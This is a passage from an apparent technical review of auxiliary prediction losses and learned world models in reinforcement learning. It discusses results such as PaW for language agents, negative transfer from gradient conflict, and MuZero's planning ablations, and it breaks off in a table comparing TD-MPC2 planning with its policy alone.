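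$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat x)-V(x'))^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[V(\hat x)]-\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}[V(\hat x)]+\mathrm{Var}[V(x')]$$

The first term is the error that training should reduce, and the last does not depend on the model. The middle term penalises the model for making varied predictions, even when the world is that varied. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to a next state worth 0 or one worth 10. A model that reproduces these odds exactly has an expected loss of 50, while one that always predicts a state worth 6 has an expected loss of only 26, even though it gets the average value wrong.

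Voelcker and colleagues call such a loss uncalibrated, because minimising it can select a wrong model even when a correct one is available. They correct it by subtracting the variance of the model's predicted values, which they estimate by drawing at least two predictions. In the example, the corrected loss is 25 for the correct model and 26 for the wrong one. On the humanoid tasks, the correction clearly helped when the value-aware loss also trained the value function, as in MuZero, but made less difference when that loss trained only the model.

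### Does the content of the prediction matter?

Earlier work had compared different things for an agent to predict. In *DeepMDP*, Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019) trained an encoder to support predictions of the reward and the next state's features, without having to predict the next image. They proved that when both prediction errors are small, the features represent the environment well and the model is accurate. Adding these losses to a model-free agent led to large improvements on Atari games.

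*When does Self-Prediction help?* (2024), an earlier paper led by Voelcker, compared predicting the next features with reconstructing the observation. It analysed how linear networks learn under each loss, then checked the conclusions in ordinary deep networks. Predicting features helped more when the agent was also learning values, while reconstruction could produce better features when it was the only training signal. Reconstruction has to account for everything that varies in the observation, including distractions irrelevant to reward. This fits the disappointing final scores of reconstruction in the UNREAL experiments.

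In *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-Conditional Predictions* (2021), Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues trained agents to predict random features of future observations, given random sequences of actions. Surprisingly, in Atari games and the three-dimensional tasks of DeepMind Lab, these predictions worked about as well as hand-designed auxiliary tasks, including UNREAL's pixel control. In a second experiment, they blocked the acting loss from changing the encoder, so that only the random predictions trained it. The policy built on these features still outperformed a standard agent trained end to end on reward.

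Training an agent to make predictions can help even if the predictions themselves would be little help in choosing a move, as with forecasts of a random feature after a random sequence of actions. To make such predictions, the encoder has to extract information about how observations respond to actions, and the policy can then use that information for something else.

The content of a prediction can still matter. The random targets were functions of real observations that followed real actions, so predicting them required learning something about the environment, whereas pure noise would have left nothing to learn. The important factor seems to be which information the encoder must keep to predict well, and some targets make it keep the wrong information.

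### Language models that predict the next observation

A language-model agent reads a text description of its situation and writes its action as text. To predict the next observation, it continues the text after the action. The same weights produce both the action and the prediction, so the agent has no separate prediction head.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, use this to add a prediction loss to ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method, PaW, works as follows:

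1. The agent attempts each task several times. Every turn leaves a record of the history so far, the action, and the observation that came back.
2. A reinforcement-learning loss on the action tokens makes actions from the more successful attempts more likely.
3. PaW appends the observation that came back to the text, after the action, and adds a loss for predicting its tokens from the history and the action.
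4. Both losses update the same weights.

These models use causal attention, so the network computes each token's probability from earlier tokens only. During training, the next observation comes after the action in the text, so it cannot affect the probability of that action. After training, the agent writes its action and stops, without generating a predicted observation.

The prediction loss can thus help only by changing the weights. However, the comparison rules out less here than it does for a network with two separate heads. Causal attention prevents the network from using the recorded outcome when it writes the action, but the network could still compute its own forecast internally first. These agents also reason in writing before they act, and that reasoning could include a guess about what will happen. A higher score doesn't show whether either happens.

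#### Noisy tokens

Lu and colleagues found that the obvious version of the loss works badly because observations contain many unpredictable tokens. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, pages are full of product codes and brand names. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the same action in the same situation can lead to different observations.

Language models are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The gradient with respect to that token's score before the softmax has size $1-p$. For a product code with $p=0.001$, this is 0.999, close to the maximum of 1, so unpredictable tokens contribute a large share of the training signal.

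PaW replaces cross-entropy with $1-p$, whose gradient has size $p(1-p)$, or about 0.001 for the same product code. PaW also drops tokens whose predicted probability is already above 0.2, so that the model doesn't keep memorising details of one particular outcome. Most of the remaining signal comes from tokens with a low but not negligible probability.

Two further measures limit the prediction loss. PaW applies it only to the 75% of turns in which the model was least certain what to do. It also sets the weight of the loss separately for each group of attempts at the same task, as

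$$\lambda=1-\frac{\text{mean return of the group}}{\text{maximum possible return}}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the weight is about 0.75, and it falls towards zero as the agent masters the task.

The table gives success rates in percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The baseline is GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each attempt relative to the others at the same task.

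| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO with PaW | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| PaW with $\lambda$ fixed at 1 | 75.5 | 67.0 |
| PaW with cross-entropy | 68.5 | 57.2 |

The agent did slightly worse with cross-entropy than with no prediction loss. This is weak evidence of harm, because the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, which was more than four points for the baseline. The gaps of nine and eleven points between the two versions of the loss are much more convincing. Both versions train on the same kind of observations, so whether predicting those observations helps can depend on how heavily the loss weights each token.

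The gains were smaller for stronger agents. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PaW raised GRPO's success rate from 77.6% to 80.6% on ALFWorld and from 66.5% to 70.5% on WebShop. When Lu and colleagues started from a better reinforcement-learning algorithm, the same model gained one percentage point on ALFWorld, which could be chance.

The largest gain came where reinforcement learning alone had almost failed. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters succeeded on 4.0% of WebShop tasks after training with GRPO alone and on 62.2% after training with PaW. With GRPO, a model learns almost nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, since none is better than the others. Failed attempts still give the model observations to predict, and learning to predict them was apparently enough for it to reach its first successes, which GRPO could then reinforce.

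### Predicting what other actions would have done

PaW learns from attempts the agent makes anyway, whereas Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, collected additional ones. Expert demonstrations show only what follows the expert's action, so at each situation in the demonstrations they had the untrained agent propose several alternative actions, carried these out and recorded the results. For example, trying to book a flight with an invalid date produces an error message.

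The language model first learns to predict the next state from the current state and the action, for both the expert's actions and the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues call this stage implicit world modelling. The model then learns to imitate the expert. Neither stage uses a reward, and nobody runs the model as a simulator afterwards.

They compared this with imitation alone for three models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, in eight environments, using the same number of training steps. The prediction stage improved results in all 24 cases, by 0.9 to 18.4 points. The smallest gain was in answering questions with a search engine, and the largest was on WebShop, where the 3-billion model's success rate rose from 41.8% to 60.2%. In a version of ALFWorld outside the training distribution, the 8-billion model improved from 63.3% to 78.1%. When they applied GRPO afterwards in three of the environments,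 the models that had learned to predict still performed better.

The two agents differ in their training data as well as their loss, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The recorded alternatives can outnumber the demonstrations by up to ten to one, and the imitation-only agent never sees them. One of the study's controls partly addresses this by training the model to prefer the expert's action to each of the same alternatives, while ignoring the alternatives' results. On WebShop, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 53.1% with this control, compared with 47.3% for imitation alone and 58.6% with the prediction stage. Training on which actions the expert rejected may therefore explain part of the gain, and training on the results of those actions seems to add more. However, the control's training collapsed within tens of steps, and 53.1% is its best result before the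 collapse.

### Rubik's Cubes

It is hard to say which facts about the world the policy needs in the environments above, but it is clear for a Rubik's Cube. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to solve scrambled cubes. The network receives the colours of a scrambled cube and learns to write out a shortest solution, move by move. It never receives the positions in between, so to choose a good next move it has to work out the cube's position after its previous moves.

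The prediction loss trains this ability directly. Extra heads, one for each coloured square (24 on the 2×2×2 cube and 54 on the 3×3×3), predict the square's colour after the moves made so far. Gupta and colleagues trained some networks only on moves, some to predict the cube's state first and learn the moves afterwards, and some to learn both together. Comparing the first and third groups nearly isolates the effect of the prediction loss, because both train on the same solutions and only the third adds the loss.

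The table shows the percentage of 3×3×3 cubes each network solved using at most three moves more than necessary, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Half the data | All the data | Half the data, then GRPO on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| State prediction, then moves | 23.5 | 24.2 | 27.9 |
| Both together | 25.7 | 26.8 | 29.6 |

Doubling the data raised the moves-only score by 0.3 points, while adding the prediction loss raised it by 11. Networks that had learned to predict also gained more from reinforcement learning. On the 2×2×2 cube, networks trained only on moves found a shortest solution in 8.0% of cases after GRPO, compared with 10.4% for those trained on moves and state prediction together and 18.8% for those trained on state prediction first. The advantage of joint training is small given the variation between runs, so the order of training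 may matter too.

A further experiment kept the training on moves short and varied only the amount of state prediction before it. Without any state prediction, the network solved about 0.01% of the 2×2×2 cubes, and GRPO did not improve on this because there were almost no successes to reward. With the most state prediction, the network solved 12.9% before GRPO and 37.7% after it.

Across 41 such networks, those whose features gave a more accurate reading of the cube's state tended to gain more from GRPO. The correlation was 0.80 for the smaller cube and 0.35 for the larger one. Excluding the networks with the least accurate readings, which behaved atypically, raised it to 0.94 and 0.84. But more state prediction also means more training overall, so the correlation alone doesn't show that better representations of the cube caused the larger gains.

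Extra state prediction had no drawback for these networks, because it took no data away from learning the moves. When the two had to share a fixed amount of data, the best split in the longest training runs gave only about an eighth to state prediction. With a larger share, the network learned more about the cube but had too few solutions left to learn how to solve it.

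## When the prediction loss lowers performance

Adding a prediction loss can leave an agent worse at its main task than training on the acting loss alone, which researchers call negative transfer. Let $P(\lambda)$ be performance on the main task after training with weight $\lambda$ on the added loss. *ForkMerge* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls negative transfer weak if $P(\lambda)<P(0)$ at the weight in use, and strong if $P(\lambda)<P(0)$ at every positive weight. Tuning $\lambda$ can fix only the weak kind. An experiment that tries a single weight can't distinguish the two kinds, so a low score may just reflect a poor choice of $\lambda$.

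### Opposing gradients

Suppose the shared encoder has only two weights. At some point in training, the acting loss has gradient $g_{\text{act}}=(1,0)$ and the prediction loss has gradient $g_{\text{pred}}=(-2,1)$. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and $-1$ for opposite ones, is about $-0.89$. A small step of size $\eta$ on the joint loss changes the acting loss by approximately

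$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}\approx-\eta\,g_{\text{act}}\cdot(g_{\text{act}}+\lambda g_{\text{pred}})=-\eta\,(1-2\lambda)$$

With $\lambda=0.25$, the step lowers the acting loss half as much as a step on the acting loss alone. With $\lambda=0.5$ the acting loss doesn't change, and above 0.5 it rises. The prediction loss changes by $-\eta(5\lambda-2)$, so it falls once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.5 both losses fall, even though the gradients conflict. With $\lambda=1$ the acting loss rises by $\eta$ while the prediction loss falls by $3\eta$. The joint loss therefore falls, and an engineer who watched only that loss would miss the rise in the acting loss.

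One remedy is to drop the prediction gradient whenever it opposes the acting gradient. In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) use the gradient of an auxiliary loss, such as prediction, only while its cosine similarity with the main gradient is zero or positive. They illustrate this with a single weight $\theta$, a main loss $(\theta-10)^2$ and an auxiliary loss $\theta^2$. At $\theta=-20$ both losses push $\theta$ upwards, so the auxiliary loss helps. At $\theta=5$ the gradients are equal and opposite, so training on the sum of the losses stops there, with a main loss of 25. Under their rule, training ignores the auxiliary loss once $\theta$ passes zero, and the main loss alone moves $\theta$ to 10.

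Du and colleagues prove that such a rule reaches a local minimum of the main loss if the steps are small enough, but they don't prove that it gets there any faster. The rule can also discard the prediction gradient when using it would lower both losses, as it would in the two-weight example at $\lambda=0.45$.

In their reinforcement-learning tests, the auxiliary loss trained the agent to imitate a teacher policy, not to predict. They used 1,000 small gridworlds and removed the larger of two kinds of reward after training the teacher, so imitating the teacher helped in some states and hurt in others. After 10,000 steps, agents that learned from reward alone scored slightly above 1 point. Agents that added the imitation loss without a gate learned faster at first but also levelled off at about 1 point, while agents with the gate reached 3. When the teacher was perfect, agents with the gate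 did worse than those that simply added the loss, because noisy gradient estimates caused the gate to block the imitation loss when it would have helped.

#### Does conflict predict harm?

Opposing gradients do not seem to be the main cause of negative transfer. Jiang and colleagues tested whether gradient similarity predicts it in image recognition, using a network that learned to classify either paintings or quick sketches, with images in other styles as the auxiliary task. Starting each time from the same partly trained network, they took one step on the combined loss and compared the cosine similarity of the two tasks' gradients with the change in validation performance. Similarity and performance change were not strongly correlated, and the harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely.

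They explain that a conflicting gradient slows the network's fit to its training data but can also reduce overfitting. To check this, they replaced the auxiliary task with a standard penalty on large weights, which often opposes the main gradient but tends to help on new data, and they saw a similar pattern. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) reached much the same conclusion on another set of image tasks, where conflict consistently made optimisation harder but did not predict accuracy on test images.

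A second task can also lower performance on the first when their gradients barely conflict. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), a network predicted both the hardness and the electrical resistivity of alloys. The two tasks' gradients were almost perpendicular on average, with a cosine similarity of $-0.0002$. Yet the share of variation in hardness that the network explained fell from 0.87 to 0.76 as the number of resistivity examples rose from 5,000 to 25,000.

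Gradient similarity may be a less reliable measure of conflict when tasks use different data. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) found, with data on molecules, that gradient similarity closely matched the measured relations between tasks when all tasks used the same molecules (a correlation of 0.94), but the match got worse as the overlap shrank. Jiang and colleagues' main and auxiliary tasks used different images, which may partly explain the missing correlation. An agent that computes its acting and prediction losses on the same batch of experience doesn't have this problem.

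The arithmetic of the two-weight example still holds, but it only describes how one step changes the training loss. The final score depends on which features the network has after many thousands of steps and how well they carry over to new situations. The sign of the cosine is therefore weak evidence of whether a prediction loss is doing harm. It is less clear how far the image results apply to reinforcement learning, because researchers often score agents in the same environment they trained in. Reducing overfitting helps less there, so conflict may matter more than it does for image classifiers.

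Jiang and colleagues' own explanation is that an auxiliary task does harm when it moves the training data further from the test data. Their remedy tests the effect on performance directly:

1. Copy the network. Train one copy on the main loss and the other on both losses.
2. After a fixed number of steps, try different weighted averages of the two sets of weights.
3. Keep the average that does best on validation data, and start again from there.

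If the auxiliary task only does harm, the search can give the jointly trained copy a weight of zero. Running two copies takes more compute than calculating a cosine, but the procedure also works when something other than conflicting gradients causes the harm.

### Limited capacity

Suppose an encoder can output only one number, which can represent either the side the reward is on or the velocity of a rolling ball. Leaving out the side raises the acting loss by 0.5, and leaving out the velocity raises the prediction loss by 2. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25, the joint loss is lower if the encoder keeps the velocity. The policy then has to guess where the reward is, and further training does not help.

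If the prediction loss usually lowered performance by using up the encoder's capacity, a larger encoder would solve the problem. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) ran a related test, without a prediction loss, in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They studied the actor (the policy) and the critic (the value function), which often share an encoder. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, PPO agents with separate encoders did better than agents with a shared one, even when the shared network had four times as many parameters. This suggests that the actor and critic need different features.

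Garcin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. An ideal actor's encoder needs only two codes, one for each decision. The current part gives no information about whether the next one is defective, so the current code carries no information about the next code. An ideal critic's encoder must track how many parts are left, because that determines how much reward is still to come, but the number of parts left is not enough to decide whether to accept a part.

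Real agents specialised in the same direction. When Garcin and colleagues gave PPO's actor and critic separate encoders, the mutual information between features at successive time steps was 96% lower in the actor's encoder than in a shared encoder, and 324% higher in the critic's. So a loss that trains the actor's features to predict the next features may preserve information the actor would otherwise discard.

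Extra information can be harmful even when there is room for it. Let $L$ be the set of training levels, $Z_A$ the actor's features, and $D/2$ a bound on the size of any state's value. The expected return on training levels exceeds the expected return over all levels by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)}$$

where $I(Z_A;L)$ measures how much the features reveal about which training level the agent is in. If learning to predict makes the features more specific to individual levels, this bound rises. That permits more overfitting but doesn't prove that any will occur.

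A dynamics-prediction loss on the actor generally made its features less specific to individual levels. It tended to improve scores for PPG and DCPG, two relatives of PPO that periodically run extra training on much larger batches, but not for PPO. Garcin and colleagues suggest that varied data matters more than the loss's exact target, because varied data encourages the encoder to learn things that hold across levels.

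#### Giving the loss to the critic

An auxiliary loss applied only to the critic can still affect the actor, even if the two have separate encoders. The actor's encoder receives no gradient from the loss, but the critic's value estimates influence which actions the actor learns to repeat, and so which data the agent collects. Garcin and colleagues tested this setup with an objective that arranges the critic's features by similarity of value. In most cases, the agent's observations then contained more information about value. In PPO, the actor's encoder extracted about the same share of that information as before, so the change came from the data, not from how the encoder worked. This bias in data collection generally lowered returns, although combining the critic's objective with a different one for the actor sometimes raised them sharply.

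The prediction loss that had mixed effects in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* also trains only the critic, and the actor is a separate network. On average, the loss made little difference when the agent collected 131,072 transitions between rounds of training, but it mattered more with 32,768. The paper conjectures that the loss lowers performance where the reward already provides enough information and the direction in which to improve the policy is easy to estimate.

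This does not fully agree with the Procgen results, where prediction helped only the algorithms with large batches. The studies differ in which network receives the loss, and Garcin and colleagues scored agents on new levels as well as familiar ones. Both sets of results give reason to distrust a single average, because a loss that prevents learning from failing in one environment and impairs it in another can appear to have almost no effect when averaged over the two.

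### Predictable but irrelevant detail

PaW had to keep unpredictable tokens, such as product codes, from dominating the prediction loss. Predictable details can also do harm. Suppose an agent controls a simulated animal that takes up 200 pixels of a 64 by 64 image. The other 3,896 pixels are background, and they make up about 95% of the terms in a loss that counts every pixel equally. If the background is complicated but predictable, learning it lowers the loss a great deal but doesn't help the agent move.

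Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, built an environment like this using Cheetah Run, a task in which the agent has to make a simulated two-legged cheetah run fast. Behind the cheetah they put one of 2,500 pictures, each a grid of randomly coloured squares. The time elapsed and the agent's previous action fully determined which picture appeared. The table shows average scores on Cheetah Run over three runs.

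| Agent | Ordinary background | Predictable pictures |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2, model-free | 736 | 565 |
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 158 |
| DreamerV3 with policy-shaped prediction | 712 | 383 |

When the background was predictable, DreamerV3 lost 70% of its score and DrQ-v2, a model-free agent, lost 23%. DreamerV3's reconstructed images showed the background accurately, but the cheetah was blurred or had disappeared into it. DreamerV3's encoder learns from the world model's losses, whereas DrQ-v2 trains its encoder for control. Unpredictable backgrounds were less of a problem, presumably because devoting capacity to them reduced the model's losses less.

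For particular agents, this problem is in the past. DreamerV3 also doesn't use prediction only as an auxiliary loss, because its policy trains on imagined experience. A model that loses track of the cheetah therefore harms both the policy's features and its training data.

Hutson and colleagues gave more weight to the parts of the image that matter to the policy. They measured how much the policy's output $a$ would change with each pixel $x_j$, then averaged this over each object in the image, using a separate pretrained network to find the objects. A pixel in object $S$ gets the weight

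$$W_S=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\left|\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

The final weight is 90% this weight, after rescaling, and 10% a uniform one. The uniform part matters because an untrained policy is not yet a reliable guide to what is important. Without it, the agent can get stuck with a bad policy that focuses the model on the wrong things and a model too poor to improve the policy.

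In addition to weighting by relevance, the remedy stopped the image encoder from recording the agent's previous action, which the world model receives separately. The score in the distracting environment was 158 with neither component, 231 with the weighting alone, 324 with the second component alone, and 383 with both. The second component was unusually well suited to this test because the previous action partly determined the background, so it would probably help less with other distractions.

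Policy-shaped prediction was unreliable on Hopper Stand, a harder task. The distracting pictures lowered DreamerV3's score from 867 to 5. Policy-shaped prediction averaged 129 with them, but only one of its three runs produced a successful policy.

### Targets that do not serve the decision

Even a prediction about the right objects can have the wrong target. *TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) provides an early example. It introduces TreeQN, which plans inside the network that scores actions. The network encodes the current observation and predicts a reward and a next latent state for each possible action, and it can repeat this for further steps. It then combines the predicted rewards and the estimated values of the predicted states into a score for each available action. The predictions are therefore part of the calculation that chooses the action.

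Farquhar and colleagues tried two auxiliary losses on the Atari game Seaquest, each with a range of weights. The first trained the predicted rewards to match the real ones, and a moderate weight on it improved the score. The second trained the predicted latent states to match the encodings of the observations that followed. It brought no benefit, so they set its weight to zero in later experiments. In informal tests, training the network to reconstruct observations did not work well either.

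They suggest that the difference comes from how each target relates to an action's score. Predicted rewards are added up to compute the score, so correcting one helps correct the score directly. A predicted latent state only has to lead to the right value, so if the network has found another internal code that does this, forcing it to match the encoder's code can interfere.

So a policy can causally use a prediction without needing it to be accurate. The evidence from TreeQN is narrow, since the search covered only one game and showed no benefit rather than a clear drop in performance. DeepMDP's later gains on Atari also suggest that next-feature prediction is not generally a bad target.

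The prediction target can make a large difference for agents that plan in a latent space. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) starts from LeWM, a world model trained to predict its own next latent state. On a planning task with three balls, agents using plain LeWM succeeded 1.1% of the time. Adding an auxiliary loss on the encoder's output raised this to 73.6%, and applying it to the predicted latent states as well raised it to 81.2%. On two other tasks, the full method gained only about four percentage points. Ordinary latent prediction apparently captured enough information for those tasks but left out essential information about the balls.

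*Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) restricts the additional targets to the quantities that define success. It adds a linear head for each quantity, which estimates it from both the encoded state and the predicted one. The heads are used only in training, and the agent still plans from an image of the goal. The method requires the designer to know what counts as success and to measure it, which is easier in a simulator than in most real settings. Both papers concern planners, so their results don't show how much a policy head would gain from the same targets.

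### Choosing objectives and when to introduce them

For robot policies, *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* compares four training objectives within one architecture:

- Imitation predicts the demonstrator's next actions from the current observation and the instruction.
- Inverse dynamics predicts the actions when also given the future video features.
- Forward dynamics predicts the future video features when given the actions.
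- Video generation predicts the future video features without being given the actions.

On RoboCasa-GR1, in which a simulated humanoid robot performs 24 household tasks under conditions like those in training, imitation alone had a higher success rate than every combination of imitation with auxiliary objectives. The paper attributes this to the auxiliary objectives diverting capacity from the policy, but it doesn't test whether a larger network would remove the difference.

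The result changed on LIBERO-Plus, which tests policies under altered conditions such as new camera angles, lighting and object layouts.

| Training objectives | Success on LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 77.96% |
| Imitation and video generation | 81.22% |
| All four from the start | 77.18% |
| Imitation and video generation, with both dynamics objectives added for the last 20% of training | 83.15% |

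Almost all of the benefit of video generation seems to occur under certain kinds of change. It raised success by 13.32 percentage points under new camera viewpoints but did not help when the robot's starting position or the layout changed. The imitation policy predicts actions without being given future video, so the gain probably comes through the shared weights. Some of the study's other policies, however, do respond to changes in the video they generate.

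Gradient alignment again did not consistently predict an objective's effect on performance. The inverse dynamics gradient was the most closely aligned with the imitation gradient, and this objective reduced performance the least on RoboCasa-GR1. On LIBERO-Plus, however, it slightly lowered success, while video generation, whose gradient was almost perpendicular to the imitation gradient, raised success the most. Du and colleagues had anticipated something like this when they pointed out that an auxiliary gradient in exactly the same direction as the main one only amounts to a higher learning rate, and that most of the benefit comes from gradients that are not perfectly aligned.

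Training with all four objectives from the start cancelled the gain from video generation. The result, 77.18%, was clearly below the 81.22% reached with fewer objectives, but it was so close to the result for imitation alone that it is only weak evidence of negative transfer relative to imitation. According to the paper, a network early in training can satisfy the dynamics objectives through shortcuts specific to the training data, such as correlations between actions and the transitions that usually accompany them. Once the network has useful features, the same objectives act as mild regularisers.

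Timing may not be the whole explanation, because the staged policy also trained on the dynamics objectives for only a fifth as long. A small weight on them throughout training might have worked equally well. The staged schedule also brought no corresponding improvement on RoboCasa-GR1, where imitation was already the best choice.

On held-out tasks from DROID, a dataset of real robot recordings, adding video generation reduced the mean squared error of the predicted actions from 0.0769 to 0.0697. This supports adding video generation when the test tasks differ from those in training, but the error measures agreement with recorded actions, not whether a robot would have completed the tasks. The models and datasets were of moderate size, and the paper acknowledges that some effects may change at a larger scale. If limited capacity is why imitation alone works best under familiar conditions,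 its advantage should shrink as the networks grow.

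## Agents that plan with their model and what happens when planning is switched off

MuZero is designed to search through its learned model before every move, so the model's predictions affect which action it chooses. Researchers can therefore measure how much worse it performs when it has to choose without searching. MR.Q succeeds without planning, which suggests that the difference could be small, at least on some tasks.

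However, the search also produces training targets, which complicates the measurement. The agent stores the action probabilities $\pi_t$ and the value estimate from the search at each step $t$. Training later feeds the next $K$ actions the agent actually took through the model and minimises (leaving out a standard penalty on large weights)

$$\ell_t=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k},v^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p^k)\Big]$$

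Here $r^k$, $v^k$ and $p^k$ are the reward, value and action probabilities that the model predicts after $k$ imagined steps, and $u_{t+k}$ is the real reward. In Atari games, the value target $z$ combines the real rewards over the next several steps with the search's value estimate for the state after those steps. The last term of the loss trains the policy to match the results of the search.

Switching off the search only after training might change performance little because the policy has already learned from the model, so a small change doesn't show that the model was useless. Removing the search from training as well would probably cause a larger drop. The agent would then have no lookahead, worse targets and worse experience to learn from, and the drop alone wouldn't show which of these mattered.

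### Switching off MuZero's search one role at a time

In 2020, Hamrick and colleagues separated these roles of planning by training variants of MuZero in eight environments. Their baseline looked only one step ahead when computing training targets and always acted directly from the policy. Other variants used the full search to compute targets, to choose actions during training, or both. None of the variants in the table searched at test time. Scores are scaled so that an untrained agent gets 0 and full MuZero, which also searches at test time, gets 100.

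| Environment | Search for targets | Search for acting in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| 9x9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Cheetah (running) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Hero (Atari) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
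| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

The baseline's median score was 46.7, so most of the benefit of search came during training, and searching at test time added only the last ten points. The test-time comparison is the cleanest because the agents in the "Both" column trained exactly as full MuZero did and differ only in how they choose actions at test time.

Search at test time made a large difference only in Acrobot and Go. Without it, the Acrobot score fell from 620 to 203, and the share of Go games won against a strong amateur-level program fell from 72% to 40%. In Sokoban, which seems to demand planning, the agent still solved 85% of puzzles, compared with 97% for full MuZero.

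In Acrobot, the agent that used search only to compute training targets learned nothing, apparently because its model was poor. When Hamrick and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing observations, that agent started to earn reward. Across the five environments where they tried the added loss, learning usually started sooner, but the general pattern didn't change.

More search at test time helped little. Hamrick and colleagues gave the trained agents, except those for Go, up to 625 simulations per move, compared with 10 to 50 during training. Scores improved slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban but fell on Minipacman. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points below normal. Planning with the real simulator instead of the learned model raised scores by a median of only about two points.

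Schrittwieser and colleagues had already seen something similar across 57 Atari games. MuZero's scores levelled off at around 100 simulations per move and were good even with one simulation, which amounts to following the policy output. The researchers suggested that the policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search". Planning helped much more in Go. Even with ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, MuZero matched an agent that searched using the real rules.

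All these figures are differences in score, so they don't show how often the search changed MuZero's move. A search that often changed the move without improving the result would look the same as one that never changed it.

### Where MuZero's model is accurate

The gains may be small because the policy is already close to optimal, or because the model is unreliable for the actions that planning would need to discover. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) investigates this with MuZero agents trained to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and play the Atari game Breakout. For many sequences of actions, it compares the total reward the model predicted with the total the real environment gave.

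The predictions were accurate over short horizons, but the errors grew with the horizon even for MuZero's own behaviour. Among action sequences of the same length, the errors were larger for those MuZero was less likely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also evaluated very inaccurately the policies that the same agent learned later. If a better policy doesn't score higher under a model, searching more deeply with that model won't help to find the policy.

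MuZero's search partly avoids the problem by staying close to what the agent already does. At each point in the tree, it tries the action with the highest value of

$$Q(z,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average return found so far for action $a$, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is about 1.25 in small searches. The term $\pi(a\mid z)$ is the policy prior, the probability that the policy output gives to the action before any search.

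Suppose the prior gives one action 99% and another 1%. The search has tried the first action 49 times, with an average return of 0.5 on MuZero's scale from 0 to 1. It has never tried the second, whose $Q$ therefore still has its starting value of 0. The formula gives about 0.67 for the first action and 0.09 for the second, so the search tries the first one again. If that average stayed the same, the search would need about 1,600 simulations before it tried the second action even once, however good that action was. (During training, MuZero adds noise to the prior at the first move, which gives unlikely actions more of a chance.)

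He and colleagues then replaced the prior with equal probabilities for all actions. To isolate the model's contribution, they also had the search estimate values from random rollouts in the model instead of the value network. Without the prior, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, planning improved on the policy output in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than planning with the real dynamics did. In Breakout, planning with the prior did not beat the policy output.

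This limits what planning can add, because the model is fairly accurate only near the policy's usual choices, where there may be little to improve. Its predictions are unreliable for choices further away, even though there may be more to gain from them.

Errors in the value function have a similar effect. Hamrick and colleagues tested a breadth-first search, which tries all actions without using the prior. Performance collapsed even when this search used the real simulator, so the learned model could not have been the cause. They suggest that value estimates are less accurate for actions the policy rarely takes.

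He and colleagues' own agents still benefited from planning. Over the course of training, MuZero scored substantially higher with its ordinary search than with the policy output alone. But the search also uses the value network, so the model may not account for the whole gain. They speculate that the model mainly helps by giving MuZero a more powerful representation of values and policies, which would make it more like a prediction loss that shapes features than like a simulator.

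### When the policy has not learned from the planner

Planning helps much more in recent results from robot control. TD-MPC2, a widely used agent for continuous control, has an encoder, a latent dynamics model, a value function and a policy. Before each action, its planner generates 512 candidate action sequences, some from the policy. It scores each sequence by the predicted rewards plus the estimated value of the final state, then generates new candidates close to the best ones. After several rounds, the agent takes the first action of the resulting plan.

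Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, compared full TD-MPC2 with its policy alone on 103 tasks. They also trained a separate small network to imitate the finished planner.

| Tasks | Full planning | Policy alone | Imitation of the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl (simulated bodies), return | 820 | 560 | 623 |
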